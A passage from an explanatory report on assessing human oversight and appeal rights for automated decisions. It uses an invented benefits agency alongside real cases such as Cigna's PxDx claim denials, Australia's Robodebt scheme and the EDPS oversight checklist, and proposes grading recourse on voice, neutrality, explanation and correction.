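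If the agency chose the 960 files at random, they would contain about 48 of the 500 wrong recommendations. Even if the reviewers recognised all 48, another 452 people would wrongly lose their payments. Team A, which spends under three minutes on every file, catches 250 errors. A quick review of every file can therefore prevent more errors than a careful review of a random tenth. But quick review finds errors that are visible in the file, such as a wrong date of birth, and a program could check for many of those, which would leave the reviewers more time for cases like Marsh's.

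The agency could also choose the files by a rule. Suppose it picks 960 in which a former employer reported a single large payment, and one in five of these recommendations is wrong. The reviewers would then see 192 errors, four times as many as in a random selection. The other 308 would take effect without review, and the agency would learn nothing about them. Agencies usually base these rules on errors they already know about, often from successful appeals. If people who need an interpreter rarely appeal, the errors that affect them will not shape the rule, and reviewers will seldom open their files.

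Selecting some files at random reduces this risk, though reviewers would see somewhat fewer errors. With 800 targeted files and 160 drawn at random from the rest each month, they would see about 166 errors instead of 192. Over six months, they would also read 960 files that the rule left out, enough to notice a common mistake. The suspensions nobody reviewed would still rest solely on automated processing, so an agency in the EU would need a law that authorises them.

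### When appeals arrive faster than reviewers decide them

A small shortage of appeal reviewers does little harm at first. At the invented agency, 216 people appeal each month, 27 of them wrongly suspended and 189 rightly suspended. If the reviewers can decide only 200 appeals a month, the queue grows by 16 each month. The wait for a new appeal, in months, is the length of the queue divided by 200.

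| Months since the shortage began | Appeals waiting | Wait before a reviewer opens a new appeal |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 96 | about 15 days |
| 12 | 192 | about 29 days |
| 24 | 384 | about 58 days |
| 36 | 576 | about 88 days |

Each month the reviewers decide 93% as many appeals as arrive, so the backlog and the wait keep growing even though no single month looks alarming. A tenant who can manage for a month without her payment would get an answer in time in the first year but too late in the second.

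The queue is also slow to clear. If the agency noticed the problem after two years and hired enough staff to decide 220 appeals a month, the queue would shrink by only four a month and take eight years to clear. If temporary staff raised the rate to 250 a month, it would take less than a year. In the meantime, the agency could take appeals in order of when the harm will occur rather than when they arrived, although this would make everyone else wait longer.

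Appeal backlogs often stop growing without any new staff, because some people give up waiting and others hear about the wait and never appeal. An assessor who finds a stable backlog should therefore count withdrawn appeals and check whether fewer people are appealing than before.

### Cigna's PxDx reviews

The best-documented dispute about very fast review concerns the American health insurer Cigna. Its PxDx process (short for "procedure to diagnosis") handles bills for treatment patients have already received. Software checks whether the patient's diagnosis code is one for which Cigna considers the procedure necessary. If it is, Cigna pays automatically; otherwise, a medical director (a doctor employed by Cigna) signs off on the denial.

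In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna's doctors had denied over 300,000 requests for payment in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The reporters relied on internal documents and former employees, one of whom described submitting 50 denials in ten seconds. At the average speed, 300,000 denials would take 100 hours of doctors' time, compared with more than 14,000 hours at the invented agency's pace.

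In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), which both sides filed in a lawsuit over PxDx, Cigna calls the figure inaccurate but does not offer another average. It says that medical directors look at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before they approve a denial.

The number of denials provides a rough check on review time that does not depend on the 1.2-second figure. According to ProPublica, one medical director denied 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. A doctor working full time on nothing else would have had about 330 hours, or ten seconds per claim. This estimate still assumes that ProPublica read Cigna's spreadsheet correctly. Former Cigna doctors said the spreadsheet's figures were total denials, and Cigna did not answer detailed questions about them.

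Cigna's defence is largely that the work needs little time. Cigna (2023) described PxDx as software that matches codes, and in its answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". The label matters little to a patient, since a simple rule can settle the outcome as firmly as a complex model. Cigna makes stronger points in a longer statement, where it explains that PxDx covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures and that the company automatically pays 94% of the claims that go through it. Doctors can resubmit a denied claim with a corrected code, and those in Cigna's network should not bill the patient for the denied service.

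A reviewer can quickly see that two codes do not match. However, the 94% figure covers claims that Cigna paid, so it does not show how many of the denials were right. Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, had bone pain, and his doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency, which a blood test confirmed. Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill because it considered the test medically unnecessary. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although one would have been hard to document without a test. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer read his medical record and found the test justified.

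Few patients appeal. Cigna estimated in an internal document that 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. PBS reports, from federal data, that American insurers issued more than 49 million denials in 2021 and customers appealed about 0.2% of them. Resubmitted claims may correct some errors that appeals do not.

The reporting also helps explain why the reviews were so short. Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary denial, which involves a nurse and a doctor, can cost a few hundred dollars to process, about as much as many of the tests. Cigna had therefore paid some claims without looking at them. In 2014 it considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list and expected to turn down 17,800 more claims a year, saving $2.4 million, or about $135 per claim. Careful review makes no financial sense for savings that small, so the insurer has to pay or refuse the claims without review. The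 insurer or its clients bear the cost of mistaken payments, while patients and doctors bear the cost of mistaken refusals.

Cigna says the savings go to employers and other clients, and its medical directors have no incentive to deny claims. But the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens warns in its draft guidance that an organisation's interest in faster and cheaper decisions can hinder meaningful human intervention. An assessor who finds very short reviews should ask how the organisation handled such cases before it automated them, to find out who has started to bear the risk.

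Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. Their health plans stated that a medical director would decide whether treatment was necessary. In its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California held that Cigna could not read this as letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". The court had to assume at that stage that the patients' allegations were true, so the ruling does not establish what the doctors did.

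### Decisions that can wait and decisions that cannot

PxDx decisions could have waited, since the patients had already received their treatment. Decisions made before treatment are more urgent, and patients may also be more likely to appeal a refusal. According to a congressional letter that ProPublica reported on, people in Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans appealed about one in five denials of prior authorisation, and about 80% of those appeals succeeded.

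Other decisions do have to be fast. When a bank's system flags a transfer as possible theft, the bank has to stop it before the money leaves. No employee can study the case first, but the bank can still limit the harm of a mistake. It can have the block expire after 24 hours unless an employee confirms it, and let the customer lift the block by confirming the transfer in a short call. Staff can also review a sample of blocks the next day, which is too late to help those customers but may improve the system for others.

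A provisional decision protects people who never complain, because the organisation has to confirm it to keep it in force. This works only if employees review each case before confirming it. If they confirm every block in batches, the customer is no better off. Some urgent decisions, such as which of two patients gets the only free ambulance, cannot be provisional or reversible. For these, the deployer has to rely on testing the system before using it.

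Benefit suspensions can usually wait, but waiting costs money. Suppose the invented agency pays claimants an average of €600 a month and gives all of them two weeks to reply before it stops a payment. It would pay about €2.85 million a month to the 9,500 people who are no longer entitled, and it might recover only part of that. It would cost less to wait only when the claimant can answer a question left open by the file. For the 960 people with a single large payment from a former employer, a two-week wait would mean paying about €230,000 to the 768 who are not entitled. The other 192 would have a chance to send a payslip before losing any income.

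### Weighing the cost of more review

American courts decide how much procedure an agency owes people by a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a case about disability benefits. Justice Powell wrote for the majority that courts should consider the private interest at stake, the risk of error and how far additional or different safeguards would reduce it, and the government's interest, including cost.

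George Eldridge, the claimant, would receive full back payment if he won, so he risked only going without that income while he waited. A hearing decision took 10 to 11 months, and the whole process took over a year. Powell accepted that this delay could cause significant hardship, though probably less than a welfare recipient would face. He expected hearings to prevent few errors in decisions that depended mostly on medical reports, and he thought the rules should fit "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions". On cost, the Social Security Administration's *SSR 76-23c* (1976), an official summary, records the Court's conclusion that the burden of earlier hearings would outweigh their benefits.

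An assessor can do a similar sum for the invented agency. Full reviews of all 10,000 recommendations would take 4,520 hours more than the reviewers have now. Suppose they would catch 400 wrong recommendations instead of team A's 250, and an hour of review costs €50:

Cost per wrongful suspension prevented = 4,520 × €50 ÷ 150 = about €1,500

By this measure, the extra reviews are worth the money if a wrongful suspension causes more than €1,500 of harm on average. A person who goes two months without a €600 monthly payment loses €1,200, so whether the reviews are worth it depends on how one counts late fees, debt and lost homes.

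That average includes some very large losses. Justice William Brennan pointed out in his dissent that Eldridge's home had gone into foreclosure and that creditors had repossessed the family's furniture. When the majority decided that it could hear the case, it accepted that Eldridge had at least a plausible claim that later payments would not make up for the harm. The agency pays for reviews, but mistakes also harm Marsh, her landlord and the local homelessness service, who have no say in the budget. An agency that counts only its own costs will therefore fund too little review.

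The cost of finding an error also varies. A half-hour review costs €25, so the agency spends €125 for each error its reviewers reach if one file in five is wrong, and €1,250 if one in 50 is. The agency can therefore start where errors are common and stop when the next one costs too much to find. It should also look for a cheaper safeguard, as Powell's second factor allows. The automatic query to employers would prevent as many wrongful suspensions as the 4,520 hours of review, probably for much less money.

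The sum leaves some things out. Jerry Mashaw, an American scholar of administrative law, criticised the Court's test in *Three Factors in Search of a Theory of Value* (1976) for paying too little attention to dignity and equality. Two agencies could have the same cost per error even if one made most of its errors about people with disabilities. An assessor can report this figure, but should also state beside it who bears the remaining errors.

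### Correcting many cases at once

Mashaw had already argued in *The Management Side of Due Process* (1974) that, as well as holding hearings, due process should require agencies to manage quality by checking decisions systematically, finding out why they go wrong and fixing the causes. He doubted that hearings could keep a large benefits programme accurate, because few claimants ask for one and a ruling in one case may never reach the officials who decide later cases.

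A sampling audit can reveal a pattern that reviewers of individual appeals might miss. Suppose auditors at the invented agency sample 400 of team A's 9,700 approvals and contact the claimants, which takes 200 hours at half an hour each. They would find about ten wrongful suspensions, about six of them involving back pay. Six similar mistakes in one report would give someone a reason to examine the rule. About 16 people with back-pay errors would appeal in the same month, but if their appeals went to different reviewers, each might look like an isolated mistake.

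However, audits do not always work. For nearly 15 years, the US Board of Veterans' Appeals sent a random 5% of its draft decisions to a team of lawyers, who told the judge about any legal errors before the Board issued the decision. Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019) analysed almost 600,000 cases in *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication* and found no appreciable effect on appeals or reversals. Because the drafts were chosen at random, this is strong evidence about that programme. They concluded from internal records that the Board's wish to report high accuracy had interfered with correcting errors. An assessor should ask who decides what the auditors count as an error, and compare the accuracy they report with what independent reviewers find in the same files.

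Coglianese (2023) notes in *Law and Empathy in the Automated State* that the Social Security Administration uses automated tools to help its appeals judges oversee a system that handles as many as 2.5 million disability claims a year.

Once auditors find a common error, someone needs the power to stop the system from repeating it. The agency should decide in advance what will trigger a stop, because managers under pressure to save money can keep asking for another month of data. The invented agency could, for example, suspend the back-pay rule whenever a monthly audit finds three or more errors with that cause. The person who decides whether to stop the system should not be responsible for meeting the savings target.

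Stopping the automated suspensions helps future claimants, but the agency also has to reopen similar past cases without waiting for people to apply. If the back-pay rule had caused 150 wrongful suspensions a month for two years, 3,600 people would have lost payments, and appeals at the earlier correction rate would have restored payments to about 280 of them in time. To find the others, the agency needs records of which rule and which data produced each suspension. An assessor can test whether the agency is able to find them by asking for a list of everyone affected by one known error.

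If an organisation will not reopen cases itself, affected people can try a collective claim. In the Cigna lawsuit, the patients want an order that would change how the company handles all such claims, which no individual appeal could achieve. But the judge dismissed their claims for unpaid benefits because they had not identified terms in their plans that entitled them to payment. He noted that American law sometimes lets a court order an insurer to process claims again under the right standard, but the patients had not asked for this. Three of the six could not challenge the use of PxDx because Cigna's evidence showed that it had not reviewed their claims that way, and they had none to the contrary. People who do not know which process decided their case may join a lawsuit that does not apply to them.

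Cigna argues that the remaining claims are too varied to try together, since each service has its own coverage policy and some patients appealed while others did not. This is a fair objection to deciding as a group whether each denial was wrong, but a weaker one to the complaint that no doctor considered any of the cases individually, because that complaint concerns a single practice. Hoff (2026), in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*, reports that on 30 October 2026, more than three years after they sued, the patients asked the court to let them proceed as a class of 3 million people.

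### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme is the clearest example of an error that individual appeals exposed but did not stop. The government piloted the scheme in 2015 to recover overpaid benefits, then expanded it and moved it online in 2016. Officials had previously made about 20,000 interventions a year to recover overpayments, and the new system could start that many in a week.

The system took a person's annual income from tax records and divided it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights, but entitlement depended on what the person had actually earned in each fortnight. Suppose a student earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year and then claimed benefits for the second half, when she had no work. The system would assume she had earned A$1,000 in every fortnight and would calculate a debt. As in Marsh's case, it would assign a correct total to the wrong dates. People could prevent this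 by sending in payslips, some of them years old; otherwise, the system used the average.

Lawyers at the Department of Social Services warned in 2014 that averaging did not fit the law, according to a Royal Commission report of July 2023. On 8 March 2017, Terry Carney, a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled that an averaged figure did not prove a debt. The government accepted the ruling in that case but continued averaging for everyone else. It did not appeal, which would have taken the question to a higher level of the tribunal, where decisions were published.

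The government at first responded to court action in a similar way. When Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court in February 2019, the government recalculated it as zero, so the court did not have to rule on the method. On 19 November 2019, officials announced that they would no longer rely on averaging alone. Eight days later, 32 months after Carney's ruling, the government conceded in a case brought by Deanna Amato that it had no proper basis for her debt.

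A group action then dealt with the other cases. When Justice Bernard Murphy approved a settlement in June 2021, he found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million of it. The government refunded the money, cancelled the debts and paid A$112 million in compensation. In September 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

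Carney's tribunal had given people a neutral reviewer, a hearing and reasons, but Australia did not require the agency to either apply the ruling to similar cases or appeal against it. An assessor can check for the same gap by taking ten successful appeals whose outcome depended on a general rule, and seeing whether the organisation changed the rule, challenged the decision or only paid the person who had appealed.

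### Whether AI could widen access to appeals

Caputo expects AI to make official records cheaper to examine, and also proposes rules for agencies that use it. An agency would keep a file on each AI system that documents its purpose, tests, monitoring and versions. If changes to a system in effect amended the rule, the agency would have to follow a public procedure again. Courts would defer to agencies that had audited their systems to a set standard. Because an agency can often use one evaluation for many decisions, Caputo expects the cost of oversight to grow more slowly than the number of cases.

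An AI tool that read Marsh's letter and the agency's policy could ask her when she had earned the €1,600, tell her which document to send and draft the appeal. This would address the main limit on the invented agency's correction rate, which is how few people appeal.

AI help with appeals would also bring in many more appeals than the agency can decide. Suppose the share of wrongly suspended people who appeal rose from 12% to 40%, and the share of rightly suspended people who appeal rose from 2% to 10%. The agency would receive 1,035 appeals a month and could decide 200. After one month, new appeals would wait more than four months, and even people with perfect evidence would get their answer too late. A deployer that welcomes AI-assisted appeals therefore has to plan to add reviewers or make fewer wrong decisions.

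The agency would be tempted to let another AI system decide the appeals. Critics can object that the agency would still need someone to check the second system. If both systems use the same payroll record, the second will repeat the first one's mistake about Marsh, and two matching decisions will look more convincing than one.

Caputo's point about reusable evaluations answers part of this objection. To estimate how often an appeals system is wrong, auditors need about as many sample cases for 100,000 appeals as for 10,000, so a few people can check a great deal of automated work. But the estimate describes the average appeal, and it goes out of date when the system or the claimants change. The proposal is also untested. Caputo says agencies could build the basic version with current technology but would need to test it in each field. To show whether the tools improve recourse, a trial would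 have to measure how many wrong decisions the agency corrected in time with and without them.

Coglianese argues that an agency can justify an automated system much as it justifies relying on a thermometer, by showing that it works as intended, and suggests comparing the system's results with those of the existing process. At the invented agency, the existing process is a reviewer who sees the same file as the system, so auditors who made this comparison would count their shared mistakes about back pay as successes. Auditors need to compare the system's results with what claimants can prove instead.

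Coglianese also wants people to still be able to deal with a human who listens to them. An agency could combine this with automation by letting the system restore payments by itself but leaving every refusal to a person. If the system correctly restored 80 of the 90 wrongly stopped payments, those claimants could have their money within days. The appeal reviewers would still face about 950 other appeals a month, so the agency would have to hire more of them or let the system refuse some appeals too. Marsh would be among the 80 only if the system could accept her payslip as evidence against the payroll record.

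## Reaching an overall judgement

An assessor who applies all these tests will usually get mixed results. The invented agency might write excellent letters and employ an impartial appeal reviewer, yet give that reviewer no power to restore a payment. The assessor then has to decide whether someone like Helen Marsh has recourse, and would get this wrong by averaging the scores.

### Why the tests should not be averaged

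Suppose the assessor gives that agency 10 out of 10 for explanation, 9 for neutrality, 3 for voice and 0 for correction. The average of 5.5 suggests that claimants have some recourse, but none of them can get a payment back. Marsh could use the clear letter to write a better appeal, but a reviewer who fully agreed with it still couldn't pay her.

Financial auditors already follow a stricter rule. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of American listed companies. Under its standard *AS 2201*, a company's financial controls cannot count as effective if they have even one material weakness, a fault that leaves a real chance of a serious error in the accounts going unnoticed. Smaller faults affecting the same account can also add up to a material weakness. Faults in an appeal route can add up in the same way. A seven-day deadline, slow post and a helpline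 that closes at five might each be tolerable, but together they could leave a claimant who works full time with no way to appeal.

The standard allows one control to compensate for a fault in another only if it is precise enough to catch the errors that the fault lets through. An automatic query to employers could therefore compensate for the agency's failure to ask claimants about back pay, but it would not help Daniel Reid, because payroll records do not show that his father was dying.

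Auditors look for errors large enough to mislead investors. A missing €600 would never matter to a large agency's accounts, but it may be a claimant's rent. An assessor of recourse should therefore judge a fault by its effect on the person, not by its share of the agency's spending.

### A minimum and a higher grade for each test

The table sets out an original proposal, which no court or regulator has adopted. It includes correction as a fourth test.

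| Test | Minimum | Good |
|---|---|---|
| Voice | The person learns of the decision in time and can put new facts to someone who must answer them and can change the result | The organisation asks for missing facts before the decision takes effect |
| Neutrality | Reviewers have no stake in the result and, when the file shows an error, override wrong outputs clearly more often than correct ones | Reviewers reach a detection rate that the organisation chose in advance for each common type of error, and treat paired files alike |
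| Explanation | The letter gives the facts and the rule that the organisation actually applied, in terms the person can check | Most test readers can find an error in a sample decision and choose evidence that would prove it |
| Correction | An appeal reviewer can replace a wrong decision before serious harm occurs, and the organisation repairs any general error that an appeal reveals | The organisation measures its correction rate, reaches a target it chose in advance, and reopens similar past cases |

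The overall grade is the lowest of the four. An organisation that misses one minimum fails, however well it does elsewhere.

This can look harsh, since an agency with one bad letter gets the same grade as an agency that offers no appeals. The assessor should therefore name the tests each agency failed, so readers can see that the first may need only a few weeks to pass. The assessor should also publish the number of wrong decisions that still stand, because an organisation could meet every minimum and still leave most of its errors in place if few people appeal.

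A fixed minimum for the correction rate would close that gap, but there is little evidence to base one on. Even in Medicare Advantage, where people can appeal and usually win, the rough upper limit for the rate was slightly under half. Each organisation should choose its own target, publish it before the assessment and defend it to the people affected.

### The European Data Protection Supervisor's report and checklist

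An organisation might prefer an official tool. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, has published a report on human oversight and a checklist based on it.

EDPS's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (September 2025) examines twelve assumptions that make oversight look safer than it is, such as the beliefs that explanations improve reviewers' judgement and that reviewers have real authority. It cites an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients in written case descriptions. They chose less accurately when the system gave a wrong recommendation with a simple, limited explanation. It also reports that some local managers in Poland's employment offices discouraged or even prohibited staff from overriding the profiling algorithm.

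In its report, the EDPS proposes that deployers presume decisions are automated where reviewers rely heavily on a system's recommendations. The report offers no legal interpretation, so the proposal does not widen Article 22 of the GDPR. But any assessor can usefully start from the same presumption and leave the organisation to show what its reviewers contribute.

The report deals mainly with review before a decision takes effect. It lists appeals with surveys, feedback forms and anonymous reports as ways to learn where a system goes wrong. Appeals are useful for this, since Marsh's payslip could expose the back-pay rule. But an agency could record her objection as feedback, correct its program in the autumn and never restore her payment. EDPS says that explanations should enable people to challenge decisions, and it endorses a proposal by the legal scholar Johann Laux that includes a right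 to go to court. But it does not specify how quickly someone must decide an appeal or what that person must be able to change.

The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* followed in May 2026, as a form EU institutions can use to assess themselves. It contains 41 statements but only 39 tick boxes. The table sorts the statements by the test each mainly supports.

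| Test | Statements | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Voice | 1 | Affected people have an accessible way to appeal |
| Neutrality, including reviewers' skill, time, authority and monitoring | 33 | Reviewers have a maximum workload; two people check high-stakes decisions independently |
| Explanation | 3 | Staff receive a plain-language summary of the system's reasoning |
| Remedy | 4 | Staff can halt the whole system without reprisal; failures lead to a search for the cause |

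Some statements could go in another row, but the imbalance would remain. Only two of the 41 concern the affected person rather than the operator. One is about appeals, and the other is about using "user feedback" to retrain or update the system. Even the second may refer to staff, since "users" elsewhere in the checklist are the people who work with the system. No statement requires the organisation to give the affected person reasons, to decide an appeal by a certain date or to repay what she lost.

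An organisation with no appeal route could therefore tick 39 of the 41 statements and report a score of 95%. The checklist is much better as a guide to first review, and many agencies would improve if they adopted its workload limits, planted errors and regular tests of how staff decide without the system. The law firm DLA Piper's commentary *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026) recommends the checklist to companies as well.

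EDPS describes the form in its disclaimer as a tool for reflection and for finding gaps, not a formal compliance assessment. It also warns that a system which needs frequent human intervention to work correctly or avoid harm has a faulty design, and should not go into use until the risks are addressed.

The warning does not define "frequent". The invented agency's reviewers override 300 recommendations a month, though that is only 3% of the total, and they miss another 250 errors, most of which come from one rule in the program. On any sensible reading, the agency should correct that rule before it relies on people to catch the errors it causes.

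### Ranking the evidence

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways to test oversight under the EU AI Act. An auditor could use a checklist to confirm that reviewers have had training on automation bias and that the system has a stop button. A researcher could instead have reviewers monitor the system for a set time and count how many errors they catch. The checklist is cheap, but ineffective oversight can pass it. The experiment needs specialists, and the organisation may have to repeat it when the system or the staff change.

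Langer and colleagues suggest combining the checklist and the experiment, for instance by adding an experiment when the checklist gives an unclear result. This could miss an organisation whose tidy paperwork produces a clear but wrong result. It would be safer to base the decision on the possible harm, so that a system that can stop someone's income is always tested with an experiment. Langer and colleagues also warn that, without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, because an organisation can justify it afterwards as the best available. That is a strong reason to choose the targets before anyone sees the results.

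The table ranks the evidence from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Policy text | What the organisation tells its staff to do | Whether they do it |
| Interviews | How reviewers understand their job and what discourages them from overriding | How often they defer to the system |
| Logs and case files | How long files stayed open, which documents reviewers opened and what they decided | Whether the decisions were right |
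| Planted errors | The detection rate for errors that the assessor thought of | Errors that nobody thought to plant |
| Re-decided samples, with contact with claimants | How many real decisions were wrong, and why | How many of those people would appeal |

Policy text ranks last as evidence because it describes an intention. A commentary on Mondaq, a legal analysis website, distinguishes between the control an organisation states, the mechanism that makes it work and the evidence that it did work. A policy stating that a person reviews every output may be accurate even when the reviewer has hundreds to clear by the end of the day. Some verification methods check little more than the policy. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) matches the Act's requirements with ways to check them, which include confirming that an organisation has documented its oversight arrangements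 and that users can switch AI functions off. Those checks establish that someone could intervene, but not that anyone does so in the right cases.

Logs are easy to overrate because they produce exact figures. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The EDPS observes that this rate may reflect trust in the tool, but also raises doubts about whether the officers made their own judgements.

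Airports already test screeners during everyday work. Threat Image Projection adds pictures of fictional weapons to luggage scans at unpredictable times, and the screener learns immediately whether she found them. A benefits agency could similarly plant errors in claims. But this would only test whether caseworkers catch errors that are visible in the file, and Marsh's file didn't show when she had earned her wages. Only caseworkers who contact claimants can find out how often files lack such information.

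The ranking applies to evidence that oversight works. Weak evidence may be enough to show that it does not, and the PCAOB likewise lets auditors rely on less evidence for a failure than for a success. If helpline staff cannot reopen a case under the written instructions, and the agency has no appeal reviewer, the assessor can fail the agency in an afternoon. It therefore makes sense to start with the evidence that is easiest to gather and save the more demanding tests for organisations that pass this first check.

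### Who should assess, and what access they need

The team that runs a system knows it best but has an interest in a good result. The PCAOB tells auditors not to rely on the work of people who lack either competence or objectivity. An assessor of recourse needs both too, and few people will know enough about benefits law, statistics and interviewing to do the work alone.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides oversight into three layers. People in the real-time layer correct single outputs, those in the systemic layer look for patterns and redesign the system, and those in the compliance layer enforce laws and contracts. The assessor should belong to none of these layers but talk to people in all three, because a caseworker may know of errors that the programmers have never heard about. These conversations can also reveal duties that nobody performs. When Gaube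 and colleagues tried their framework on a hiring process, they found a risk that two overseers would each leave the responsibility to the other. The assessment should also include advice workers and former claimants, who know which letters people misunderstand.

EU institutions already have an outside authority, the EDPS. *Towards trustworthy AI in the EU public administration* (EDPS, 2026) sets out its new role under the AI Act as market surveillance authority for the AI systems they use. The EDPS has no such role over a national benefits agency, where an ombudsman, a public audit office or the national data protection authority could appoint the assessor. If the agency chooses and pays the assessor, the assessor may hope for another contract. Laux's proposal includes fixed terms or rotation for people in such roles, which would reduce this problem.

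The assessor needs access to:

- the reviewers' instructions, targets and appraisal rules
- complete case files and logs, including those of failed appeals
- a copy of the system that can process test claims without affecting anyone
- the reviewers' normal queue, in order to plant errors
- claimants, including people who never appealed.

The assessor must also be free to publish. When England's exam regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to set grades in 2020, about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. According to EDPS, the Royal Statistical Society had offered to help review the algorithm but was asked to sign non-disclosure agreements, and Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how Ofqual used the algorithm.

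If an organisation refuses access, the assessor should not assume what the missing evidence would show. The PCAOB allows auditors to give an opinion only if nobody has restricted their work. An assessor of recourse can likewise publish "no verdict" with a list of what the organisation withheld, unless the available evidence already proves a failure.

### What happens when the measures become targets

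Once managers judge staff by one of these figures, it may stop measuring what the assessor wants to know. The Independent's *Department for Work and Pensions 'has outrageous target' to reject 80%* reported that staff reconsidering benefit decisions at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) worked to a performance indicator under which they were to uphold 80% of the original decisions. A minister denied in January 2018 that this had ever been a target. Buscombe (2018), in *Social Security Benefits*, said that DWP had used the figure only to find areas where first decisions might be poor, and had since dropped it because of the confusion.

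Both accounts could be accurate. If reviewers uphold far fewer than 80% of decisions, the first decisions may well be poor. But the reviewers themselves produce the figure, and if they know managers are watching it, they can improve it by turning people down. Disability Rights UK's *Victory for claimants as Government agrees to reform PIP & ESA process* reports that a parliamentary committee had heard of "pressure to turn out numbers" and of reconsiderations that rubber-stamped the original decision. This does not prove that the indicator was the cause. DWP could have avoided the risk by asking people outside the review team to decide a sample of cases again.

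An override target is just as easy to meet, since team B would meet any target that team A met and still leave almost all the errors in place. A high override rate is also hard to interpret because, as DLA Piper points out, it may mean a poor system, inadequate training or a confusing screen.

Reviewers can satisfy a minimum review time by leaving one file open while they work on another. Targets for speed do more damage, because they reward staff who accept outputs quickly. EDPS reports that managers in Australia's Robodebt scheme set targets for the volume of debt notices, and that many employees processed notices without properly reviewing them, although in theory they could have overridden the system.

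Even a detection rate can mislead, because managers can plant errors that anyone would notice and reviewers may learn to recognise test files by their invented addresses. An agency can also shorten its appeal times by recording difficult objections as "enquiries". Financial auditors vary their tests from year to year so that companies cannot predict them. Assessors should do the same, and should have outsiders decide which outputs were wrong. EDPS recommends reporting error detection and override frequency to management, which is sensible as long as managers do not turn them into quotas.

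### The verdict on the invented agency

This verdict concerns the invented agency when team A reviews decisions first and an appeal reviewer can restore payments. The agency's suspension letter explains how to appeal, but it still says only that Marsh's income changed and that a staff member checked the decision.

The agency fails. Its system makes 10,000 recommendations a month, of which 500 are wrong. The first reviewers stop 250 of these before they take effect, and appeals correct about 19 more in time, which leaves about 231 wrong suspensions in place.

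| Test | Finding | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Voice | Claimants can send new facts to someone who must answer and can restore the payment, but nobody asks for those facts before the payment stops | Minimum |
| Neutrality | Reviewers have no stake in the result and override 50% of wrong recommendations but only about 0.5% of correct ones; they miss back pay because the file does not show it | Minimum |
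| Explanation | The letter omits the sum, the month and the rule, so Marsh cannot check them | Fail |
| Correction | The appeal reviewer can restore a payment, usually in time, but the system then repeats the same error | Fail |

Three changes would help, in the order shown. For the letter's figures, we assumed that it doubles the share of wrongly suspended people who appeal, from 12% to 24%.

| Changes in place | Wrong suspensions a month | Corrected in time | Still standing |
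|---|---|---|---|
| None | 250 | about 19 | about 231 |
| A query to employers about when people earned their wages | 100 | about 8 | about 92 |
| The query and a letter with full reasons | 100 | about 16 | about 84 |
| The query, the letter and appeals decided in order of urgency | 100 | about 17 | about 83 |

The employer query matters most because it prevents 150 wrongful suspensions. Reviewers now receive about 16 more appeals a month than they can decide, and the query would remove about that many, so the backlog would stop growing. To test the query, auditors should contact the claimants in a random 400 suspensions each month. Without the query, they would find about six back-pay errors. Finding none in one month would not prove much, but if they found none in 1,200 cases over three months, they could be fairly confident that fewer than about 25 a month remained.

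To test the new letter, the agency should send it to a random half of the people whose payments it stops, send the old letter to the rest, and count the correct reversals in each half. Over six months, it would expect about 23 correct reversals with the old letter and 47 with the new one. Because the split is random, each half should contain about the same number of wrong suspensions, so the agency can compare the letters without identifying them all. Outside caseworkers should re-decide a sample of the appeals, in case the reviewers have become more lenient.

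Deciding urgent appeals first adds only about one correction a month, but it protects the gains from the letter. The letter would generate roughly 11 more appeals a month than the reviewers can handle. If delays meant that they decided only 40% of appeals in time, corrections would fall from 16 to about seven, so the agency also needs extra reviewer hours. The agency can measure this by comparing the date each successful claimant received the money with the date her rent was due.

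With all three changes, the agency could reach the minimum on every test if it also fixed other general errors as appeals revealed them. About 83 people a month would still lose money they were entitled to, mostly because they never appealed. The query would keep the system from suspending Marsh again in August over the same €1,600. It would not help people whose payments stopped for the same reason in earlier months, so the agency would have to find those cases in its records and reopen them.
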